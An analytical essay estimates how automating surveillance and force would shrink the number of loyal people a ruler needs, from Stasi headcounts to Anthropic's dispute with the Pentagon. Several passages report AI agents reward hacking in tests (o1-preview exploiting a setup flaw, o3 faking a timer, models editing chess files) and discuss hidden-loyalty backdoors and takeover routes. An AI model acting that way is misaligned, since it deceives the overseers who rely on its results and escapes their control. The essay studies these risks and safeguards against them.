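The table also shows how likely a refusal is to succeed if each holder decides independently. In one case each has a 20% chance of refusing a particular order, and in the other a 70% chance.

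| Holders who must agree | Refusals that stop the order | Chance of stopping it (20% refuse) | Chance of stopping it (70% refuse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.03% | 17% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.7% | 53% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 6% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 26% | 97% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 67% | 99.8% |

A single holder would stop the order 20% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second. Requiring three of five holders to approve is therefore a weaker check than relying on one person if most holders tend to obey, because the obedient majority outvotes the one who objects, and a stronger check if most tend to refuse. A ruler who appoints the holders himself may welcome majority control, since he can choose people likely to obey. Requiring four or five of the five to approve, or taking the appointments out of his hands, would constrain him more.

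The ruler's power to dismiss holders matters as much as the threshold. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order. Nixon lost a great deal of public support, but he needed only one willing person and could keep going down the list until he found one. If a ruler can replace holders overnight, the loyal coalition includes one willing successor for each post rather than the current holders.

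The number of loyal holders a ruler needs also depends on whether the holders must agree to start the machines or to stop them. If the machines keep running until four of five holders vote to halt them, the ruler needs only two loyal holders, since the other three can't reach four votes. If any one holder can halt them, he needs all five. If one administrator can change the voting rule, the holders' votes matter only while that administrator leaves the rule alone.

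### Would the machines obey?

The count so far has assumed that machines obey the people in charge of them. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Veitch (2025) doubts that they will. He argues that authoritarian states control people through threats and through virtues such as loyalty and sacrifice, and that neither works on AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). A state can't jail an agent, and any loyalty it displays is only simulated. He concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run.

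Veitch argues from what AI is like, without any tests, and overestimates what the argument proves. A ruler needs his robots to carry out his orders reliably, which people can test, but he doesn't need them to love him. In selectorate theory, a challenger offers a leader's backers a share of the treasury, but a machine that wants nothing can't be won over this way.

Tests of AI agents in 2024 and 2025 are not reassuring for rulers. In the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024), the AI company OpenAI describes a test of hacking skills in which the system its model o1-preview was supposed to break into failed to start. The model passed in a way its testers hadn't intended, by finding a misconfigured part of the test setup and using it to start the system with a command that printed the answer.

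METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that leading models sometimes cheated on programming tasks. In one run, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to make a program faster but instead rewrote the timer so that the program always seemed fast.

Palisade Research, another organisation that tests AI, told models to beat a strong chess program. It reported in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025) that o1-preview often tried to cheat without encouragement, for example by changing the file that recorded the pieces' positions. Some other models cheated only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

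None of these systems was guarding a ruler, and newer ones have since replaced them. Their failures also differ from a soldier's refusal to shoot a crowd, because these agents exceeded their permissions in pursuit of a goal that people had given them. A security robot with the same fault might shoot at a minister's car, and it would be no gentler with protesters. So a ruler has reason to be nervous about automating his guards, but his subjects have little reason to hope that the guards will refuse orders.

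Machines could also fail together. An analyst should treat many police who refuse orders for the same reason as one unit, and 10,000 robots running the same software are an extreme case of such a group. Copies don't always behave alike. For example, o1-preview cheated in some games and played others normally. But if even a tenth of the robots went wrong at once, the ruler would have 1,000 armed machines out of control.

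A ruler who knows about these faults will keep people to supervise the machines. If each of the 1,000 robots at guard posts seriously oversteps its orders once every 10,000 hours, there will be 876 incidents a year, more than two a day, and he will need operators who can step in at any moment. With an error rate a hundred times lower, there would be about nine a year, and he might decide to accept them. Unreliable machines therefore make him keep people in his loyal coalition whom he could otherwise drop.

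### A dictator captured by his own AI

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI poses a greater danger to the ruler than occasional accidents. In *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview with the Romanian news site SpotMedia, he says autocrats have usually had most to fear from their own subordinates, who overthrew them or turned them into puppets. An autocrat who gives AI too much power might become its puppet instead. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. In a dictatorship, it would have to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". According to Deccan Herald, he also warns in his book *Nexus* (2024) that a surveillance system powerful enough to control everybody could sometimes act against the autocrat's interests.

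The guardianship dilemma still applies when machines are the guards, even if the AI has no ambitions of its own. If a ruler replaces officials and spies who used to contradict each other with one system that identifies disloyal people, he can't check its answers. He could buy a second system from another developer, but then he would depend on two sets of developers. Two copies of the same system would be cheaper, but they would probably make the same mistakes.

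Harari has no example of a ruler whom an AI has captured, and his scenario requires a system that can plan and manipulate over a long period. A person could manipulate a ruler through a much simpler system. Whoever trains or adjusts the AI that advises the ruler can influence what he believes, as a chief of staff does by choosing which reports reach him. The AI's developers may therefore belong in the winning coalition, alongside the generals.

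A ruler who takes Harari seriously has a reason to keep several human advisers and to automate slowly. But he may take the risk anyway if a rival is winning because of automation or protesters are outside the palace.

### If better training solves the problem

Developers have strong commercial reasons to make AI stay within its authority, and they may well succeed. That would remove the danger of machines attacking the wrong target or manipulating their owner, but it would also remove one of the ruler's reasons to keep human supervisors. A ruler with reliable machines could therefore manage with fewer people.

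Forethought argues that an AI-enabled coup is a risk whether or not people learn to make AI pursue the goals they choose. If they learn how, they can make it loyal to one person. If they fail without noticing, somebody could still take power with AI that later turns on him. A coup becomes less likely only if AI is obviously unreliable, because fewer people would dare to use it. On this view, the tendency of AI agents to cheat and overstep their limits gives some protection against anyone who wants a private army of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise treats a takeover by the people who control AI as a separate danger from a takeover by AI itself.

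Unreliable AI agents may protect against a coup, but that protection isn't worth preserving, since they also harm plenty of people who have nothing to do with one. Reliable training doesn't have to favour the ruler. Developers could use the same methods to make military AI refuse illegal orders, and such a system would be harder to bribe or frighten than a general. But it would refuse only until someone retrained it, so the people who can retrain it belong in the count of loyal people a ruler needs, even if they never give a robot an order.

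## Adding up the total: a worked estimate

This example uses an imaginary country of 16.4 million people, the population of East Germany in 1989. It has 1,640 active opponents, and its ruler bans something everyone would like to do, such as reading foreign news. The penalty is ten times the gain from breaking the ban, so a one-in-ten chance of punishment is enough to deter people. Most of the inputs below come from the earlier worked examples, and all the totals are illustrations, not estimates for any real state.

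### One country, run in three ways

A *people-only state* employs as many people as the Stasi had in 1989, with 91,015 staff and 173,081 informants.

In a *mixed state*, software reads everyone's messages and people do the rest. The software wrongly flags one innocent person in 100 each month, so the ruler needs about 9,900 officers to check the alarms. To be able to punish one person in ten if the whole country breaks the ban, he also needs 32,800 enforcers, each handling 50 cases a year. Another 1,000 operators keep the software running, though that number is a guess.

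In an *automated state*, the software wrongly flags only one innocent person in 1,000, and about 1,080 officers check the alarms. Machines do most of the enforcing, so each enforcer handles 5,000 cases a year and 328 are enough. The 1,000 operators look after armed robots as well as the software.

| | People-only state | Mixed state | Automated state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informants | 173,081 | 0 | 0 |
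| Officers who check alarms | Part of the staff | 9,900 | 1,080 |
| Enforcers | 91,015 (all staff) | 32,800 | 328 |
| Operators | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 264,096 | 43,700 | 2,408 |
| Inhabitants per person | 62 | 375 | 6,800 |

The fall from 264,096 to 2,408 overstates the effect of automation, because it compares the number of people a government employed with the number a formula requires. The Stasi's size had little to do with any immediate threat. Gieseke shows that its staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982, while relations with the West were improving, and that growth slowed only when the economy was in serious trouble. East Germany's rulers could probably have managed with fewer people.

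A fairer comparison uses the same method to estimate the workforce with and without software. Without software, reading all the messages would take 82,000 people. Adding the same checkers and enforcers as in the mixed state would bring the total to 124,700, or one for every 132 inhabitants. On this comparison, software cuts the workforce to about a third of its size, instead of a sixth.

The people-only total also depends on whom we count. BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's files, says the foreign intelligence branch had 4,600 staff and 13,400 informants inside East Germany. Leaving them out lowers the total to about 246,000, if the 173,081 includes those informants. Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* puts the East German army at about 120,000 in peacetime. Adding the army while still counting the foreign branch raises the total to 384,000, or one for every 43 inhabitants.

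The automated state's 328 enforcers are the least realistic number in the table, because each would have to make 5,000 arrests a year, which nobody can do. The partly automated police force described earlier still needed 17,200 officers, mostly for arrests and searches. If the ruler needs that many here, his total rises to 19,280, or one person for every 850 inhabitants, which is more realistic given what robots can do at present.

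Jie Lian, who described the calibration dilemma with Anastasopoulos, makes a similar point in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026). AI lets autocrats see far more, but they still have to enforce what they want, and their henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. Such enforcers make up three-quarters of the workforce in the mixed state.

### Which guesses matter most

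The table changes one weak input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Range | Mixed state | Automated state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent people wrongly flagged | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 33,980 to 43,700 | 1,508 to 11,228 |
| Share who would break the ban | 1% to everyone | 11,228 to 43,700 | 2,084 to 2,408 |
| Risk of punishment needed to deter | 10% to 30% | 43,700 to 109,300 | 2,408 to 3,064 |
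| Operators | 100 to 10,000 | 42,800 to 52,700 | 1,508 to 11,408 |

The mixed state's total depends mostly on how people respond to the ban. If 99% of them would obey it willingly, the ruler needs about a quarter as many people. If they ignore any risk of punishment below 30%, as one estimate suggests, he needs two and a half times as many.

In the automated state, willing obedience has little effect on the total, which falls by only 324 people if nearly everyone accepts the ban. The number of operators and the rate of false alarms matter most, and each can change the total by nearly 10,000. Under the calibration dilemma, though, reducing false alarms means missing more opponents.

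Nobody has measured how many operators such a state would need. The earlier examples ranged from 168 people for one Predator drone to one commander for more than 100 vehicles. The 24,000 drones and robots needed to cover 200 cities would require 2,400 mechanics if each maintained ten machines, and 24,000 if each maintained one. So 10,000 isn't a safe upper limit.

Software also needs more people than its buyers may expect. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that a surveillance model learns from past behaviour, so the state has to keep retraining it as the people it watches adopt new slang, change their routes and switch platforms. Keeping control of software also takes people, such as those who write and read regulatory filings. Since March 2022, China's internet regulator has required major platforms to file details of their recommendation systems, along with self-assessments, and to update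 the filings when the systems change.

The automated state needs 284 people if all four inputs are at their most favourable for the ruler, and 20,884 if all four are at their least favourable. Even the higher number is about a sixth of the 124,700 people that the people-only state needs by the same method. We can therefore be fairly confident that a fully automated state would need far fewer people, but we can't tell whether it would need hundreds or tens of thousands.

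A government that people willingly obey can need as few staff as one that uses machines to control a country where everyone wants to disobey. Suppose a ruler has the automated state's software and operators but leaves enforcement to human police who each handle 50 cases a year. If only 1% of the population would break the ban, he needs 328 officers, and his total is again 2,408.

### From the workforce to the loyal coalition

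The loyal coalition consists of the people whose refusal would bring the ruler down and whom no one could replace in time. Suppose the ruler has a winning coalition of 50 people and faces a nationwide uprising that lasts a few weeks.

The estimate for the people-only state excludes the 173,081 informants, since the ruler could do without their reports for a few weeks. The staff are harder to judge. According to Gieseke, about 51% of them had operational jobs, broadly defined to include managers and technicians. The others mostly guarded buildings, typed, handled supplies or were still in training. Only 15% of all staff were officers who did the political work itself. If soldiers or police could take over the guarding, the ruler needs between about 13,700 loyal staff, counting only those officers, and 46,400, counting everyone in an operational job.

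In the mixed state, if the operators stop working, the ruler can leave alarms unchecked for a few weeks and work from old lists. But he has no spare enforcers, because he needs all 32,800 when everyone wants to break the ban, so they all count toward the total. If ten of his 50 backers are police commanders already among the 32,800, the backers add 40 people, for a total of 32,840.

The automated state has a much shorter list:

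- None of the officers who check alarms and none of the enforcers count, because alarms and fines can wait.
- Of the 1,000 operators, 600 count. They work in five shifts of 200, and each shift needs 120 people to run the machines that guard the ruler. If those machines stopped for an hour, a crowd could enter the palace.
- Five people hold the codes for ordering the machines to use force, and any three of them can approve an order, so three count.
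- Twenty developers can change the software, and all of them count.
- The 50 backers include two of the three loyal code holders, so they add 48 people.

The total is 671. It includes the 20 developers because they could harm the ruler even if they never refuse an order. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways in which someone could take over an automated military, including backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders and cyberattacks. If a single developer can insert a hidden instruction, the ruler needs all 20 to be loyal. If two developers have to approve every change, he can tolerate one who isn't loyal. Choosing loyal staff can't protect him from a foreign government's hackers, however.

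| | Workforce | Loyal coalition |
|---|---|---|
| People-only state | 264,096 | About 13,700 to 46,400 |
| Mixed state | 43,700 | 32,840 |
| Automated state | 2,408 | 671 |

Automating surveillance cuts the workforce by five-sixths but may not shrink the loyal coalition at all, because most of the people it removes are informants the ruler could easily spare. Automating force then shrinks the coalition by 98%. So when someone claims that surveillance software will let a dictator rule with a handful of people, an analyst should ask who will make the arrests and break up the crowds.

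Three code holders could block an order to shoot by refusing, whereas it would take 81 of the 200 operators on duty to stop the machines.

### What fifty backers cost

The ruler also has to pay his backers enough to turn down a rival. The private-goods formula gives the amount as

*M* = *R*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *dW*/*S*),

where *R* is revenue, *d* is the discount factor, *W* is the number of backers and *S* is the number of people a successor could choose them from. With *d* at 0.9, fifty backers drawn from 5,000 people cost 10.1% of revenue. If only 60 people in the country could do the backers' jobs, the same fifty cost 40%. The table assumes revenue of $10 billion.

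| People who could fill the 50 places | Share of revenue | Yearly pay per backer |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10.1% | $20 million |
| 500 | 11.0% | $22 million |
| 100 | 18.2% | $36 million |
| 60 | 40.0% | $80 million |
| 55 | 55.0% | $110 million |
| 50 | 100% | $200 million |

A small coalition is cheap only if the ruler can replace its members. As the pool they are drawn from shrinks, their cost barely changes until the pool is only a few times larger than the coalition, and then it rises steeply. With a pool of 60, the fifty members take more than twice the 18.2% of revenue that the 5 million backers took in the invented democracy.

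In the bottom rows, the coalition is more than half the selectorate, so the original model no longer holds and the ruler only has to block a rival. If the rival needs 50 people out of 60, 11 loyal ones are enough to stop him. This works if the backers provide votes. If they provide skills, and the machines need 50 people to run them, neither the ruler with his 11 loyal people nor the rival with the other 49 can run the machines. The formula therefore fits operators better than voters, and an analyst should first establish whether the backers provide votes or skills.

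Only a few of the fifty are likely to be irreplaceable. Suppose five of them are the only people who can run the weapons system, while the other 45 come from a pool of nearly 5,000. Any successor would need the same five, so they risk nothing by deserting. A rival who shares the $10 billion equally offers each backer $200 million for the first year, and the ruler has to match that for the five every year. The other 45 stay for about $20 million each. In total, the ruler pays out 19.1% of revenue, more than half of it to the five.

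That figure assumes the rival pays everyone equally, but he doesn't need to. He can fill the other 45 places with outsiders who would accept very little now for a chance of a place later. He could then offer the five $2 billion each, and the ruler would have to spend all his revenue to match it. Few rivals could make such an offer credible, but the five might not need a rival, since they could demand more money by jointly threatening to stop work.

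A ruler in this position would want to train possible replacements for his backers. If he enlarged the pool from 60 to 100, he would save about $2.2 billion a year, or $55 million for each person trained. *Policy Failure and Political Survival* (2020) argues that backers fear exclusion more when more people could replace them, so he wouldn't have to promote any of the trainees. An analyst who hears that only a few engineers understand a country's weapons software should find out how many people are learning it.

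Rulers can't always enlarge the pool. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe a leader who must keep the support of a few people from a small pool of tribal leaders. They expect him to spend heavily on his supporters, without much benefit to the public, and to be unusually willing to change his policies in return for foreign aid. A ruler with fifty irreplaceable technicians might need a foreign sponsor for the same reason.

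### Common errors

Analysts often start from a badly wrong headcount. In the 1980s, Western publications that relied on their intelligence services put the Stasi's full-time staff at about 25,000, less than a third of the real number. Honecker later claimed he had believed it was about 35,000 because Mielke told him so, though Gieseke finds this hard to believe. An outsider's estimate of a secret force should have a range wide enough to allow for errors this large.

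Even an accurate headcount shows only who is on the payroll, not who is loyal. At the end of November 1989, the Stasi's successor office had 85,447 staff, about 94% of the October number. Most of the fall was a statistical trick, because the office had stopped counting two groups of employees. Yet on the night of 4 December, soldiers of its guard regiment gathered on the parade ground and complained that they had served "in the name of criminals". Within days the leadership rated the regiment's fighting value at zero and dismissed its commander.

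The collapse in morale began with the party leadership rather than the guards. After the protests of early October, the leadership shrank from using force and banned shooting at demonstrators, and the staff increasingly felt abandoned by it. Gieseke finds that they rarely attempted a crackdown on their own initiative. They were still on the payroll and mostly at their desks, but no longer of much use to a ruler.

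Another common mistake is to leave out substitutes. Suppose the people-only state needs 46,400 loyal Stasi staff, and the army could send 20,000 soldiers to do part of their work within a day. The ruler then needs only 26,400 loyal Stasi staff. But if the soldiers are conscripts who would refuse for the same reasons as the Stasi staff, they don't count as substitutes, and the ruler still needs 46,400.

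Analysts can also underestimate the total if they judge it from a quiet year. If only 1% of people in the mixed state want to break the ban this year, 328 enforcers keep order, and an observer could reasonably conclude that the whole system needs about 11,200 people. The system needs nearly four times as many when everyone wants to break the ban.

Weaknesses in a ruler's coercive forces can also go unnoticed in quiet years. Dragu and Gieczewski note that regimes rarely have to use their entire coercive force, and that when it fails in a crisis, the ruler usually loses power before he can repair it. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, experts widely expected its army to win quickly, partly because of its budget and equipment. It did much worse, which Dragu and Gieczewski blame on corruption. If better surveillance allows governments to predict and stop unrest early, as *Gradual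 Disempowerment* suggests it might, quiet years will become more common and there will be fewer chances to learn how the police would behave in a crisis. An analyst should therefore record when each force last received an order that it had good reason to refuse, and treat any force without such a date as untested.

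## What a smaller coalition changes, and how to keep it large

In the worked example, automating force cut the loyal coalition from 32,840 people to 671. Selectorate theory predicts that a leader who has to please fewer people will provide fewer public goods, keep more money and stay in office longer. Strictly, this prediction is about the winning coalition, which had 50 members in both states. But a ruler also has to keep enforcers willing, and public goods are one way to do that.

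Cash rewards get cheaper as the number of loyal people falls. Suppose a water system costs $10 million and each loyal person values it as much as $1,000 in cash. The ruler of the mixed state builds it, because paying 32,840 people $1,000 each would cost $32.8 million. In the automated state the cash costs only $671,000, so the ruler pays it instead of building the system, unless the extra tax from a healthier population would cover the cost of building.

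### Income without workers

Tax also gives a ruler a reason to build schools. Suppose each dollar spent on schools eventually adds $4 to people's earnings, and the government takes 30% in tax. The government gets back $1.20, so even a ruler who doesn't care about his people gains by building schools. If machines do most of the work and a dollar of schooling adds only $1 to earnings, the government gets back 30 cents and loses 70.

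*Gradual Disempowerment* makes this argument about whole states. Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, it attributes much of the spread of schooling and political rights to governments' need for citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century. If AI systems earned most of that income instead, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would lose little by neglecting its people. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies and governments that refuse to automate fall behind those that do. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI to draft and interpret the laws.

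*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) names the problem after the "resource curse", the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals are often badly governed. The problem depends on machines replacing nearly all workers. In *Breaking the Intelligence Curse* (2025), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Drago discusses one barrier to that, the practical knowledge that workers have never written down. A government funded by AI profits would still have taxpayers, but they would be a few very powerful companies. Unless the government owned or seized these companies, their executives could bargain hard, and some might belong in the winning coalition.

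### Evidence from oil states

Oil is the closest thing so far to income without workers. Saudi Arabia's state oil company earned about $161 billion in profit in 2022, more than $2 million for each of its roughly 70,000 employees.

The evidence that oil keeps dictators in power is fairly good but disputed. The political scientist Michael Ross found that since about 1980, dictatorships with a lot of oil have been much less likely to become democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over many decades and found no such effect. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the effect appeared only after governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies in the 1970s and began to keep most of the profits. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes (2015) found that oil protects dictatorships mainly from rival groups that would set up another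 dictatorship, perhaps because it pays for larger armies. So oil money may help a ruler more against his own insiders than against his people.

Equatorial Guinea offers some support for the prediction of larger rents. Teodoro Obiang has ruled the country since 1979, and American prosecutors said that his son had amassed more than $300 million on an official salary of under $100,000. But Obiang had ruled for more than a decade before the country's big oil discoveries, so oil can't explain how he stayed in power in his early years.

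Public goods fit the theory less well. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens free schooling and health care, and Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending when revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011. But citizens are only about a tenth of the residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and foreign workers, whom the state can deport, do most of the work. A ruler with oil income and few citizens can easily afford to buy them off. The evidence therefore suggests that when a ruler's income doesn't depend on workers, people lose their say in government more reliably than they lose public services. Norway kept both, but it was a democracy long before it found oil.

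Even a state funded by oil depends on the workers who produce it. In the autumn of 1978, strikes cut Iran's production from nearly six million barrels a day to less than two million within weeks, and the Shah left the country in January 1979. A state that drew its income from AI would likewise depend on the people who run its data centres and power stations, for as long as those still needed staff.

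### What could still limit the ruler

A ruler who needs few people may still have dangerous rivals among them. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders removed about two thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. Kaire similarly argues that a few cohesive backers constrain a dictator more than many divided ones. There is therefore good reason to doubt that automation would make any one ruler safe. But rivalry among insiders helps the public much less, because an insider who takes over the machines needs no more people than his predecessor did. The public gains only if the losing faction looks for allies outside the inner circle.

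Succession is a harder problem for the ruler. An heir named to control the machines after him has a reason to take power early, but if he names nobody, his backers have a reason to fight over who succeeds him. Backers may also desert a dying leader, as Mugabe's did. Forethought suggests that AI could keep pursuing a ruler's goals long after a coup. If backers believed it would also keep paying them after his death, they would have less reason to desert, but nobody knows whether such a promise would be credible.

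Foreign rivals once gave rulers a reason to educate and arm their people. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the same competition now pushes states to automate, so I think rivalry gives large powers little reason to keep depending on their people. Foreign governments can also withhold chips and parts, but they often care more about alliances than about a ruler's subjects. For example, the United States sold F-14s to the Shah of Iran and stopped supplying the country only after he fell.

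### Five ways to keep more people necessary

Unlike these limits, the rules Forethought recommends are designed to protect the public. The table covers five of its proposals, with suggested warning signs in the last column.

| Measure | Whose cooperation a plotter would also need | Who could remove it | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent suppliers of military AI | Developers at other companies | The defence ministry, by buying from one company | Most armed systems run on one company's model |
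| Nobody directs enough systems for a coup | Other commanders | The head of state or defence minister | One officer's order moves systems in several commands |
| AI that puts the law above the leader | Legislators and judges, or the people who train the model | Whoever can retrain the model or change the law | In tests, the model obeys an illegal order from the leader |
| Audits for hidden loyalty | Auditors and more of the company's staff | Company executives, or a government that shuts auditors out | The model in use differs from the one the auditors examined |
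| Access shared among institutions | Officials, legislators and auditors with equally good AI | The company or government that runs the model | Legislators learn of a powerful system only after somebody has used it |

Using several suppliers makes it unlikely that one developer secretly controls everything, but it gives more developers a chance to cheat. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of building in a hidden loyalty that nobody detects. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that all the machines serve a plotter. With three independent suppliers of equal size, that chance falls to one in 8,000, but the chance that at least a third of the machines serve a plotter rises to 14%. A third is well above the 10% of machines that Davidson thinks could be enough if the rest did nothing, so using several suppliers works only if the other machines, or the people in charge of them, would resist.

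The 10% figure also shows how strict a limit on commanders has to be. If no officer directs more than 2% of the systems, a plot needs at least five officers to reach 10%. But a head of state can give orders to all the officers, so his orders would need several people's approval too. Forethought suggests that judges might have a veto.

AI that follows the law is harder to design than it sounds. Forethought points out that in a constitutional crisis each side claims the law supports it, and that some steps towards a coup, such as building a hidden loyalty into an AI system, may not be illegal. Very cautious rules also make the system less useful, which gives a leader a respectable excuse for dropping them.

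The success of an audit depends on how much the auditors can see. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Forethought wants auditors to see the training code and its history as well, and to record a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. If one developer is far ahead of the others, nobody outside may know enough to audit its model, and the developer's own auditing software could share the model's hidden loyalty.

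Sharing access also means more people could misuse the system. Forethought proposes sharing strategic planning tools widely, giving hacking tools first to those who protect critical systems, and restricting military tools while having several government bodies oversee them.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still thinks they would help, partly because leaders may consider a coup only when they see a clear opportunity. Removing the safeguards could also warn outsiders, who can't easily see a plot but can often see a government drop a second supplier or dismiss its auditors.

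### What governments and companies had adopted by late 2026

The Pentagon has several AI suppliers. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for general AI work, not armed robots. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't limit how many weapons one person may direct, and no government is publicly known to have set such a limit. The Pentagon issued the directive and can change it.

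Companies have gone further in their published rules. OpenAI's rules for its models prohibit their use for mass surveillance. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026, Claude should refuse to help any group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate control. But the constitution covers Claude's general-access models and allows for specialised models that don't fully fit it, so a military version might not follow it. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes.

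Forethought considered contracts between AI companies and governments an especially promising way to share control, but the largest military buyer rejected the idea within a year.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

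Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that lawmakers didn't anticipate when they wrote existing laws. The second argument shows a gap in the proposal for law-following AI, since a system that obeys the law will still help with any surveillance the law permits.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps compel it to provide Claude under the Defense Production Act. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

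In August the Californian court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though it agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. In September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another statute by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this statute covers a supplier with no hostile intent, while the dissenting judge thought it required malice. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the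 case.

Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from doing anything. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used Claude. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If any one of four suppliers can do the job, all four have to refuse before a refusal matters. Buying from several companies protects a country against a hidden loyalty in one of them, but it also makes each company's refusal easier to ignore.

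Refusing was also expensive. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts, and the company told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A spokesperson told MeriTalk that the Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

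The appeals court's reasoning may matter more than the penalties. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even though Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. By that logic, the government might exclude a model because its developers had trained it to refuse certain orders. The ruling concerned limits on lawful uses, so a model that refused only illegal orders might fare better. But a buyer who worries about refusals in battle may not care about the difference.

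The Pentagon's side has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military faces uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. A few unelected executives are also a poor substitute for public control of the army.

A statute would answer this objection better than a contract. If Congress banned the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, the ban would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from. One official removed the contractual limits with a memorandum, but repealing a statute would normally take 218 representatives and, under the Senate's usual rules, 60 senators. A president could still order officials to ignore the law, and the result would then depend on how many of them he needed and how many refused.
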